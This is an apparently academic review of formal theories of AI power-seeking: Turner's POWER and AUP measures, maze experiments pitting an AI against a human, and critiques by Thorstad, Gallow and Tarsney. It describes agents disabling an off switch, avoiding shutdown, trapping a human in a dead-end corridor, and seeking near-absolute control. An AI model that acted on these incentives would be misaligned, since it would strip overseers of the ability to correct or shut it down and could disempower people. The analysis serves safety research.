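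None of those goals was about crates, and Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, which would explain why preserving its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also protects the one the designers forgot. However, the grid worlds are tiny, and a random reward for every state is bound to involve the crate's position. In a large environment, most random goals might have little to do with anything people care about. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of goals related to the task would work when the agent can't observe everything. Turner also reports that, in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, AUP avoided side effects without doing worse at the task.

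In the off-switch world, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone, even though it then can't reach its goal, but a simple learning version of AUP disabled the switch. An example with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, shows why. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next step instead. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the action determines whether the agent runs forever or is shut down.

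Rob Miles raised the same difficulty about the agent in a box. Optimal values already include whatever the agent could gain by acting later. A version of AUP that plans ahead avoids the problem by comparing longer sequences. It measures what the agent could still achieve after disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. Turner reports that this version got the best outcome in all five worlds, while the ordinary agent failed in three. When he changed the planning version to penalize only losses, it failed the off-switch test again.

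AUP is also related to counting states. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner shows that this method is a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state, which is to be in that state.

### POWER in a maze

The calculations above work because the environments are small. In a larger one, a researcher can estimate POWER by drawing many reward functions, finding the best policy for each and averaging the results. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments of this kind in a maze of 31 squares. The agent can move to a neighboring square or stay put at each step, and the rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1.

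At γ = 0.01, the agent had the most POWER at junctions, as the formula predicts for an agent that gives almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step. At a dead end it can stay or go back, so it should score about 2/3. It has three choices in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so it should score about 3/4 and 4/5 there. A far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) had the most POWER near the middle of the maze, where it can reach any square fairly quickly. The differences between squares are small for this agent, because every move in the maze is reversible and neighboring squares can therefore differ by at most 0.01.

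Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They assumed the AI learns much faster than the human. The human first learned the best policy for each of its goals while the AI moved at random. The researchers then fixed the human's policies and let the AI learn its best response to each of them. The score they call the human's POWER is what those fixed policies earn once the AI has learned, so it probably understates the power of a human who can change plans.

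Each agent can be on any of 31 squares, which gives 961 combinations of positions. The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for every combination, then measured the correlation between the two scores on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 1 when the agents always had the same goals. When their goals were unrelated, it was negative, meaning that positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In one comparison at γ = 0.1, with the human on the same square both times, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction.

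In these runs, the agents could pass through each other and stand on the same square, so neither could get in the other's way. They still affected each other because the experimenters drew a separate reward for every combination of positions, so a square worth 0.9 to the human could become worth 0.2 when the AI moved.

A small calculation shows how this produces a conflict. Suppose a short-sighted human has two possible moves. If the AI has to stay where it is, the human can pick the better of two rewards, worth 0.67 on average. If the AI could go to either of two squares, each of the human's moves leads to one of two rewards, and the human can't tell which, so the human can only pick the better of two averages, worth 0.62. The AI doesn't have this problem because it has learned what the human will do, which fits Harris and simonsdsuo's finding that the human's position made little difference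 to the AI's POWER.

The negative correlation therefore depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards. If each agent had cared only about its own square, then as long as the agents could pass through each other, neither agent's position would have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation across the 961 combinations would have been zero. The assumption that agents care about each other's positions isn't absurd, since people often care about what others are doing, but the result doesn't show that any two agents with unrelated goals will compete.

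In a second set of runs the agents couldn't occupy the same square. The correlations were as follows.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule reduced the conflict for short-sighted agents. Both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both did better by keeping apart. When the AI was right beside the human in the corridor, the human's POWER fell from 0.680 in the earlier comparison to 0.640 under the new rule. This was slightly below the 0.651 the human now had when the AI was at the junction.

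For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was inside a dead-end corridor in the maze and the AI was close enough to block the way out. The human's POWER was much lower in those positions. The effect appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised the researchers. Below that level, being able to trap the human made no visible difference to the AI's POWER.

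The blocked corridor looks more like an ordinary struggle for power than the first result does, because one agent can physically take away the other's options. But the AI benefits mainly because its rewards depend on where the human is. If they depended only on the AI's own square, it would have little reason to block the corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal, not systematic, and suggest repeating the experiments with other ways of drawing the rewards.

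## Which states and which goals should count?

The scores in the two-halls example depend on treating each room as a single state and giving each state its own random reward. The modeller makes both choices before calculating the scores, and different choices can reverse the ranking of the halls.

### Splitting a dead end

Suppose one of the rooms contains a dial with three positions that controls nothing. If the model leaves the dial out, the room is a dead end, with a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of 0 bits. If the model includes the dial's position, the room becomes three states, and the agent inside can choose any of them at the next step and stay in it. The agent gets the best of three independent reward draws, so the room's POWER rises to 3/4, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The room now has the same scores as the right hall, even though only its description has changed.

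Putting the dial in one of the left hall's rooms also changes how the halls compare. A far-sighted agent in the left hall can now settle in any of four states, so POWER there is close to 4/5, while POWER in the right hall stays at 3/4.

The split raises POWER only if the agent controls the dial and goals differ over the dial's position. If the dial spins at random, the agent can expect only the average of the three rewards, and POWER stays at 1/2. If goals differ only slightly over the position, POWER rises only slightly. Suppose 90% of each reward is a number that all three positions share, and 10% is a number specific to that position. The room's POWER is then 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.525, barely more than a dead end's. A modeller can therefore make up for an overly detailed description by choosing the goals carefully, but has to decide how much dials matter.

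Several people suggested to Turner that what looks like one dead end might be a million different states that seem similar to us, in which case his theorems would imply that optimal policies tend to head for it. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that modellers can't simply assume this. A trained agent receives observations and sends out actions in fixed formats. As long as its next observation depends only on its current observation and action, those formats and the workings of the task determine the model. For example, saying that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man leads to 5 googolplex different states is a false claim about the format of the agent's observations.

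This is a good reply when we know exactly how a particular agent is built. But the format can also contain trivial differences. Many arcade games let a player who has lost type three initials, which gives 17,576 possible final screens. An agent that observes the screen can choose among them, so by Turner's rule a lost game has a POWER of about 0.9999. A living player's POWER is at least as high, because the player can lose later and type the initials then, but the two scores are nearly the same. The rule also gives different scores to two otherwise identical robots in the same house if one has a sharper camera.

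### When states record the past

One of Turner's critics imagined a student who keeps a blog that nobody reads, where he writes about every action he takes. If the state includes the blog, two different courses of action can never lead to the same state.

With |A| actions available at each step, there are |A|ⁿ possible sequences of n actions. The final state reveals which sequence the agent chose, so its empowerment is

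log₂ |A|ⁿ = n log₂ |A|

If the state includes a record of the agent's actions, the agent's empowerment doesn't depend on its position. A robot with three actions has 59,049 possible sequences over ten steps, which gives it 15.8 bits of empowerment. It has the same 15.8 bits when locked in a cupboard, because the record distinguishes trying to cross the room from standing still, even if the robot ends up in the same place. Randomness in the environment doesn't change this, since the record shows what the agent did regardless of what happened next.

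POWER fails in the same way in a deterministic environment. From every position with the same number of steps left, the future branches into an identical tree of new states. If each state gets an independent reward from the same distribution, all those positions have the same POWER.

This can easily happen with a chatbot, whose state might be all the text in the conversation so far, including its own messages. If the chatbot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window, and the state includes those messages too, then losing the customer doesn't reduce its POWER.

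Turner also worked out what happens to the claim that most goals favor some actions over others when goals concern whole histories. In a small version of his example, an agent faces four lamps. At the first step it either switches itself off or stays on. At each of the next four steps, it can flip one lamp or none if it is on, and it has no effect on anything if it is off. A goal assigns a different number to every possible outcome, and each way of shuffling those numbers among the outcomes also gives a goal.

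| What the goal depends on | Outcomes if the agent switches off | Outcomes if it stays on | Share of shuffled goals that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| Everything the agent observes | 1 | 625 | 99.8% |
| Everything it observes and does | 625 | 625 | 50% |

An agent that stays on can produce any of 16 final patterns, in a total of 5⁴ = 625 ways. Switching off is best only when the goal assigns its highest number to an outcome that requires switching off. This happens in one case in 17 when goals are over final states, and in one case in 626 when they are over observations. When goals also cover actions, staying on is no longer favored, because staying on and switching off each have 625 outcomes and are equally likely to get the highest number.

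In a deterministic environment that runs for a fixed number of steps and offers the same actions at each one, a utility function can assign a number to each complete record of actions and observations, or history. For any such function and any two actions, exactly as many rearrangements of the function make the first action strictly better than the second as make the second strictly better than the first. Some goals over histories still favor survival, such as lighting as many lamps as possible. But most rearrangements reward an arbitrary sequence of movements, and Turner says that an agent pursuing one optimally would look as if it were twitching at random.

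The last row of the table depends on the odd assumption that an agent that has switched itself off can still choose what goes into the record. A security camera would show only a motionless machine, so the 625 outcomes would be reduced to one. We could instead leave the agent running and seal its motors in a small box. It could then do nothing to the outside world, but its movements inside the box would still change a sufficiently detailed state.

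The most detailed description may have this problem everywhere. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the exact present state of the world fixes its past, including everything agents have done. A prisoner who taps on the wall leaves the air molecules in a different arrangement than if he had sat still, so at that level of detail he can always bring about new states.

### Goals that favor a dead end

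Even when the states are well chosen, the measure also depends on which goals are counted. Every action is the best one for some goal, and averaging over a distribution of goals doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to decide which goals it includes. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

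A less extreme distribution can have the same effect. Suppose a fraction p of goals assign a reward of 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else, and the rest assign each state an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of p + (1 − p)/2. A state from which the agent can move permanently to either of two others, but can't shut down, has a POWER of 2(1 − p)/3. The shutdown state therefore has more POWER when p is greater than 1/7, or about 14%.

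Random goals can still identify something useful when the states are well chosen. Beal and Smith (1994), in *Random Evaluations in Chess*, studied chess programs that scored positions with random numbers. A program that searched further ahead beat one that searched less, even though the numbers contained no information about chess. The usual explanation is that a move that leaves a player with more options gives her more random numbers to choose from, so the program favors mobility, which is also valuable in real chess.

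But the rules of chess already define what counts as a different position. If a position also recorded which way each knight was facing, and players could turn their knights as part of any move, a player with two knights would appear to have many options even when she was about to be checkmated.

### Comparing every arrangement of a goal

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by comparing states across all its permutations. A permutation keeps the same rewards but changes which states get them. They call the full set of permuted distributions an orbit, and compare two states by counting how many distributions in the orbit give each state more POWER than the other.

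In the two-halls example, we can assign five different rewards to the five rooms in 120 ways. The right hall has three of the five rooms, so it contains the room with the highest reward in 72 of these assignments, and the left hall does in the other 48. These counts are the same for any five different rewards.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement favors the left hall, the rewards of its two rooms can be swapped with those of two rooms in the right hall. The new arrangement favors the right hall, which now has the rewards that made the left hall win, plus a third room. Different arrangements that favor the left hall turn into different arrangements that favor the right hall, so at least as many arrangements favor the right hall as the left. The same reasoning applies whenever one state's options contain a copy of another's.

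This deals with the distribution in which every goal is to be shut down. Its orbit also includes a distribution in which every goal is to be in the first room, another for the second room, and so on, and each counts equally. A state that offers a permanent choice between two others therefore scores higher than the shutdown state in two of the three distributions that affect the comparison.

However, the method often can't rank two states, because neither state's options contain a copy of the other's. Tarsney likewise concludes that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power, so the claim that power is useful for many goals may have limited value for predicting behavior. The comparisons also hold only between pairs of states. Turner and colleagues note that state A may have less POWER than B under most distributions in an orbit, and B less than C under most, without both being true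 under most of them.

The vote also doesn't solve the problem of how to describe the states. Adding a three-position dial to one of the left hall's rooms brings the number of final states to seven, which gives 5,040 ways to assign seven rewards. If the agent is far-sighted enough to care only about where it ends up, the left hall now wins 2,880 to 2,160.

The main objection is that some arrangements of a goal are more likely than others in practice. Turner and colleagues accept this, acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls the approach of counting every arrangement equally "designer neutrality" and argues that it doesn't tell us what will happen given the choices human designers actually make. He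 says that if most arrangements of a good goal are bad, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment. He also cites results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that such weak assumptions support only a few general tendencies, such as preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance.

Designers' mistakes don't look like random shuffles either. In one case that Thorstad describes elsewhere, a system was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on end instead. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Both systems pursued something close to what their designers wanted. A shuffled reward function, by contrast, might rank a state with the brick under the table highest and one with it on the windowsill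 second.

Turner himself has since criticized the link to real goals on different grounds. He argues that a reward function usually adjusts the system's policy during training, and that we shouldn't assume the system adopts it as a goal.

These are strong objections to using permutations to predict what an agent will do. They matter less if the aim is only to measure what a state makes possible, since a prison cell is a bad place to pursue most goals whether or not anyone has them. But treating all goals equally means treating all states equally, so we still have to decide what counts as a state.

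### Measuring freedom of choice

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure how much freedom of choice a person gets from a menu (a set of options from which she can pick one). Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus.

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom. This excludes any judgment about how good the option is.
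2. A menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them. This makes additional options count.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom. This excludes any judgment about how similar the new option is to those already there.

They proved that only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies all three axioms. The menus {a} and {b} rank equally by the first axiom. Adding c to both gives {a, c} and {b, c}, which rank equally by the third. Repeating this shows that all menus of the same size rank equally, and the second axiom, extended by the third, ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

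Their own example shows what is wrong with the third axiom. A traveler who can go only by train has as much freedom as one who can go only in a blue car. If both gain the option of a red car, the axiom implies that they still have equal freedom. But the first can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the color of her car. As with the dial, the count treats two cars as being as different as a car and a train.

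Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from a different idea. A person choosing a menu today may not know what she will want tomorrow. He assumed that she never ranks a menu below a smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them after the menu has grown won't improve it either. So if a red car is no use to someone who has a blue one, it is still no use once she can also take the train. From these assumptions he showed that she ranks menus as if she were adding up the best option under each of several possible tastes:

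V(M) = Σ max u(x, t)

For each taste t, we take the highest value of u(x, t) among the options x in the menu M, and then add up these values. Suppose there are two tastes, one that assigns 1 to travelling by car and 0 to travelling by train, and one that does the opposite.

| Menu | Number of options | Kreps's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 1 |
| Blue car | 1 | 1 |
| Blue car, red car | 2 | 1 |
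| Train, red car | 2 | 2 |
| Train, blue car, red car | 3 | 2 |

Neither taste distinguishes between the red car and the blue one, so the red car adds nothing if the blue one is already available, but it does add something if only the train is. Kreps's formula therefore doesn't have to satisfy Pattanaik and Xu's third axiom.

POWER has almost the same form. Menus become the futures available from a state, tastes become reward functions, and the sum becomes an average. Kreps started with a person's ranking of menus and worked back to tastes that would explain it, although more than one list of tastes can explain the same ranking. The main difference with POWER is that the modeller chooses the goals first and derives a ranking of states from them.

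That choice can remove the formula's advantage over counting. With independent, uniform rewards, the POWER of a permanent choice depends only on the number of states to choose from, so it ranks menus by size, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require. Averaging over goals therefore improves on counting only if the goals give more similar rewards to some pairs of states than to others. If each goal gives the red car and the blue car similar rewards, adding the red car to a menu that has the blue one increases POWER little or not at all.

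In *Evaluating Choice*, Jones and Sugden (1982) held that a new option adds significantly to a person's choice only if someone with reasonable preferences might choose it. Adding a car with no brakes to the traveller's menu would therefore not increase her freedom, and neither would adding a dial that controls nothing. Without the restriction to reasonable preferences, every option would count, because some strange goal would favour it.

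If only reasonable preferences count, somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and may exclude preferences that are merely unusual. The restriction makes sense for measuring how much worthwhile choice a person has, but it could badly understate what a malfunctioning machine can do, because the machine may pursue something no reasonable person would want. A better measure for such a machine would be based on which differences between outcomes matter to the people affected, rather than on which outcomes a reasonable agent would choose.

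### Choosing the states

The simplest response to trivial differences is to use coarser states. If we merge the three positions of the dial, the room's POWER goes back to 1/2. But merging can hide power that matters. If the states don't record whether the vase is whole, the robot's ability to break it isn't counted. If they record only the number of people in a building, the ability to replace one person with another isn't counted either.

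Deciding which states to merge takes judgment, because the structure of the environment alone can't show that the choice of room matters in the two-halls example and the position of the dial doesn't. Suppose we merged states whenever they have the same pattern of future moves. This would merge the positions of the dial, since the agent can move from any of them to any other. But it would also merge all five rooms, because in each of them the agent can only stay where it is.

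Another option is to count only differences that the agent can detect. This gives a definite answer for a given agent, and it is close to Turner's proposal to let the agent's observations determine the states. It excludes the exact positions of air molecules but still counts the dial, which the agent can see. It also fails for an agent that remembers everything it has done, because that agent can tell every history apart and so gets n log₂ |A| bits in any position. Finally, it misses effects that the agent doesn't detect, as in the example of the factory on the river.

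John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests looking at which features of a thing affect events far away. Noise between a thing and its distant surroundings hides most of its details, so only a summary gets through. For example, the rest of a computer responds to whether a transistor is on or off, but not to its exact voltage. The gravitational pull of a distant star depends on its mass and position, but not on how the plasma inside it swirls.

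An agent whose goals concern distant things therefore has reason to control the summary but little reason to control the details. This holds for many goals, so agents that want different things may compete to control the same few features. Wentworth gives the example of a strategy game such as StarCraft. Given enough time, a player can move her units anywhere and replace her buildings. What she can do in the long run depends mainly on her resources, so two positions with the same resources are nearly equivalent for long-term purposes.

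This is the most promising of these ideas because it gives a reason for ignoring some differences. The position of a disconnected dial doesn't count because it affects nothing outside the room, and the words in an unread blog don't count unless someone starts reading it. Unlike a restriction to reasonable preferences, this test doesn't require anyone to approve of the goals.

It isn't yet a measure, and the usual models don't make it easy to build one. A Markov decision process treats the whole state of the world as a single object, with no parts that could be near or far from each other. Wentworth would instead use a network of separate variables, some of which the agent controls, and trace how they influence one another. Even the two-halls example would need more detail about whether the agent's choice of room affects anything outside. If it doesn't, the five rooms are as trivial as the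 positions of the dial.

What counts as noise also depends on what an agent knows. A small detail, such as the flap of a butterfly's wing, may change the weather a month later. Wentworth argues that such effects depend on so many other details that an agent missing even one of them can't predict the result. An agent with incomplete knowledge therefore can't use the wing to control the weather, though an agent that knew every detail might be able to.

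Goals can also concern something nearby. Turner pointed out in response to Wentworth that some agents might not care about the distant summary at all. The people an agent affects may also care about things with no distant effects. A machine that can hurt an animal in a remote barn has a power that matters, even if nothing outside the barn ever changes as a result.

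## Is power useful to every agent by definition?

Some definitions of power make it useful to every agent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. More power is then certain to be useful, because a helpful ability without costs can't leave an agent worse off. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense. That is no reason to predict that advanced machines will hoard candles, so the definition gives us no reason to predict that they will seek power.

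The definition also makes power depend on what the agent wants. For example, fame helps an actor but hampers a spy. If we don't know an agent's goals, we can't say what its power would consist of, or whether it would leave anyone else worse off.

Other researchers define power as having more options. Gallow thinks power is less clearly useful under this definition. A long menu takes time to read, so a diner may sensibly prefer a short one, and having more options than other people can provoke their resentment. Anyone who defines power this way therefore still has to prove that it is useful.

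### Do most goals favor more options?

POWER measures how well an agent could do on average across many goals, so Gallow's charge may seem to apply to it. The charge holds for an agent that has to choose a position before it learns its goal. If the agent expects the same immediate reward in every position, its best choice is the one with the most POWER, because POWER is a rescaled version of the later reward the agent can expect there.

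An agent that already has a goal is in a different situation. It cares how well it can do at that goal, and an average over other goals may be a poor guide. Turner and colleagues therefore ask a separate question, which is how many goals make a given action the best one. Their answers depend on the layout of the environment. To see how, we can add an off switch at the fork in the two-halls example:

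- fork → off, permanently
- fork → left hall → room 1 or 2
- fork → right hall → room 3, 4 or 5

Going right gives the agent a copy of everything it could do by going left, in the same number of steps, with room 5 as an extra option. Turner and colleagues swap rewards as before to prove that when one action offers a copy of another's options in this way, at least as many arrangements of any reward function make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. The first action also leads to at least as much POWER under at least as many arrangements. The proof assumes that the agent can't return to the fork or reach either hall by another route. The result holds at every discount rate, so it covers both short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

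This result doesn't cover the off switch, because an agent that switches itself off reaches its final state in one step, while an agent that enters a hall needs two. For a very short-sighted agent, only the next state matters, so switching off, going left and going right are each best for a third of the arrangements.

A second theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so we can compare the sets of states in which the agents could settle. If one set contains a copy of another, and the two don't overlap with each other or with the remaining possibilities, then at least as many arrangements make it optimal to end up in the first set as in the second. This example has six final states. Switching off is best for a sixth of the arrangements, going left for a third, and going right for half.

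The theorem covers only where such agents settle, not how they get there. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. For most goals, somewhere else is a better place to stay forever, but the robot may still cross the center on its way there. Being switched off is different because it is permanent, so an agent that would rather settle elsewhere has to avoid it entirely.

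None of this is true by definition. If we moved two rooms from the right hall to the left, the same theorems would imply an advantage for going left. The theorems also don't apply to many environments, because irregular chance events can prevent one set of options from being an exact copy of another.

### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues also prove that the action leading to more POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. In their counterexample, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals.

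A chain of three islands gives the same numbers. A traveler can sail to island A or island B. One-way ferries run from A to B and from B to C, and she can stay on any island for as long as she likes. Suppose she is very far-sighted and her rewards for the islands are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. From A she can settle on any of the three islands, so her POWER there is 3/4. From B she can settle only on B or C, so her POWER there is 2/3.

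If A is her favorite island, she should sail to A. If she prefers B or C, she should sail to B first, because going through A wastes a day. Each island is equally likely to be her favorite, so sailing to A is optimal for a third of goals and sailing to B for two thirds.

A has more POWER because the two mistakes lead to very different losses. A traveler who prefers B or C but sails to A loses about 0.38 on average, once, while a traveler who prefers A but sails to B can never go back and loses 0.25 on average every day from then on. POWER is an average, so a large loss for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many, whereas counting the goals for which an action is optimal ignores the size of the losses.

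The claim that most goals favor actions that lead to more POWER is sometimes false, so it isn't a tautology. It holds at a fork where the two sides lead to separate final states and one side's final states include a copy of the other's. The islands are not such a fork, because the traveler can reach B and C whichever way she starts.

The example also shows that "useful for most goals" is ambiguous. Sailing to A is best for few goals, but it keeps every goal within reach while giving up little. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the island example, two plausible accounts give opposite answers about whether sailing to A is useful for most goals.

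### Ranking positions without knowing the goal

Tarsney tries to define power without reference to the agent's goal and then prove that agents will tend to choose power. He compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) they make available. He imagines an agent with a randomly generated goal. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any goal in advance, and must have no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. The agent maximizes its expected utility and picks at random between positions that are equally good for its goal.

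The simplest ordering is inclusion. One position has more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. The fork in the original two-halls example has more power than the right hall, because the agent at the fork can still reach all three rooms on the right and two others as well. Suppose an agent with a strict preference among the five rooms can choose between staying at the fork and being carried into the right hall. If its favorite room is on the left, which happens 40% of the time, it prefers the fork. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it picks at random. It therefore chooses the fork 70% of the time. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the position with more power in this sense.

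To get certainty, he uses a stricter ordering called interiority. One position has more power than another if it lets the agent improve on every lottery the other offers, whatever the agent wants. Suppose a clumsy robot can make any one of three outcomes 50% likely, with 25% for each of the others. After an upgrade, it can make any of them 80% likely, with 10% for each of the others. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the robot, the upgrade raises its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85. The upgrade would also raise expected utility under any other goal, unless the robot were indifferent between all three outcomes. A random agent therefore chooses the upgrade with probability 1.

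Both orderings compare positions outcome by outcome, so neither can rank the left hall against the right hall, which lead to different rooms. Permuted inclusion lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing positions. The right hall then has more power than the left, because it offers a relabeled copy of the left hall's rooms and one more room.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up, which leads to a fixed lottery, or down, which lets it pick between two lotteries.

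| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery for going up becomes the first option for going down. Going down therefore offers a copy of that lottery plus another, so it gives an agent more power. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and any agent with the opposite preference will go down. A random agent is equally likely to do either, because the extra option appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway. Tarsney proves that a random agent has at least an even chance of choosing the position with more power in this sense, but the chance may be no better than even. When he combines relabeling with interiority, the chance is again better than even.

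### Are these results trivial?

Tarsney's definitions differ from the one Gallow attacks because they don't depend on the particular agent's ends. Gallow's charge might seem to apply to them too, since agents unsurprisingly like having more lotteries to choose from. Tarsney replies that his theorems are elementary but not tautological, except perhaps in the sense that all mathematics is.

He gives two reasons for finding the results interesting. One is that they imply agents would give something up to gain power. The clumsy robot, for example, would accept some risk of its worst outcome in exchange for the upgrade. With a risk of p, its expected utility is (1 − p) × 0.85, which exceeds 0.625 when p is below about 26%. With interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything would accept some such risk, though how much depends on its goal.

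The other reason is that the orderings cover several things that people already consider useful. A dead agent faces a single lottery, over whatever happens without it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive gives it at least as much power by inclusion as dying. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because someone who has seen a weather forecast can still pack as she would have without it. Money may improve an agent's chances at nearly any goal, which would bring it close to interiority.

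I think this is a good reply to the charge of tautology, because whether a real choice fits one of the orderings is an empirical question. Someone could discover that money closes off certain goals, or that a living agent affects events even when it does nothing. But this also limits what we can conclude from the theorems, since most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's options exactly.

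### Positions that no measure can rank for everyone

It would be more convenient to have a single number that ranks every position and predicts which one a random agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no such number exists unless we know more about the agent's goals. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions:

- A veto, with which the agent rules out one outcome and the other three each have a 1/3 chance.
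- A boost, with which the agent raises one outcome's chance to 1/2 and the other three each have a 1/6 chance.

An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, which makes the veto worth 1 and the boost worth 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, which makes the veto worth 1/3 and the boost worth 1/2. Nearly all random agents will therefore choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both cases can treat every outcome alike, so not knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to determine which position has more power.

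POWER gives each position a number only because the modeler has already chosen a distribution of goals. With independent, uniform rewards, the veto and the boost both score exactly 0.6. Agents still prefer one or the other, since half of the goals favor the veto and half favor the boost. A different distribution could break the tie in either direction.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every possible lottery, so no position can be better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The power to make any one of the four outcomes 97% likely, with 1% for each of the others, would be worth 0.97 to the agent that is hard to please, far more than the veto or the boost. It would be worth 0.99 to the agent that is easy to please, just short of the veto's 1.

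How much these theorems predict therefore depends partly on how much power an agent could gain. If a future AI system could take near-absolute control, most goals would give it some reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up too much. If it had many rivals of similar strength, as people do now, seeking power would carry risks and close off other options, and the theorems would predict little about its behavior.

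### From useful to sought

A position can be useful to an agent that doesn't try to reach it. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

Gallow therefore studies which choices randomly drawn desires would make rational. In a one-off choice between two actions, such desires are equally likely to favor either. In a series of choices, they tend to favor actions that lead to more choices later, but this isn't the same as favoring survival. He imagines a game in which an agent can stop and live, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans would probably play.

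Thorstad adds a third claim to Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would be likely to pursue power). The third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Agents can pursue power without going that far. Most people, for example, pursue money by working for a salary, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

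A measure of power can directly support Goal Realization for a stated environment and class of goals. The theorems about optimal actions also support a limited form of Goal Pursuit. An optimal policy takes account of everything in the reward function, including any weight it gives to fairness or the welfare of others. So when going right is optimal for most arrangements of a goal, it is optimal all things considered for those arrangements. But we can predict from this what agents will do only if they act optimally and their goals resemble a random draw from those arrangements.

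Thorstad doubts that counting the rearrangements of an agent's values that favor an action shows how likely the agent is to take it. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the arrangements, but he is no more likely to commit one.

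He also shows that the counting argument can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network that the agent can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep. With 95 of these states and the five rooms, Dreamland is best for 95% of arrangements, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there. If we answer that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then, as with the disconnected dial, we can't rely on a simple count of states to show that agents will avoid being switched off.

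POWER and Tarsney's orderings measure what one agent can do, not what happens to everyone else, so neither alone supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

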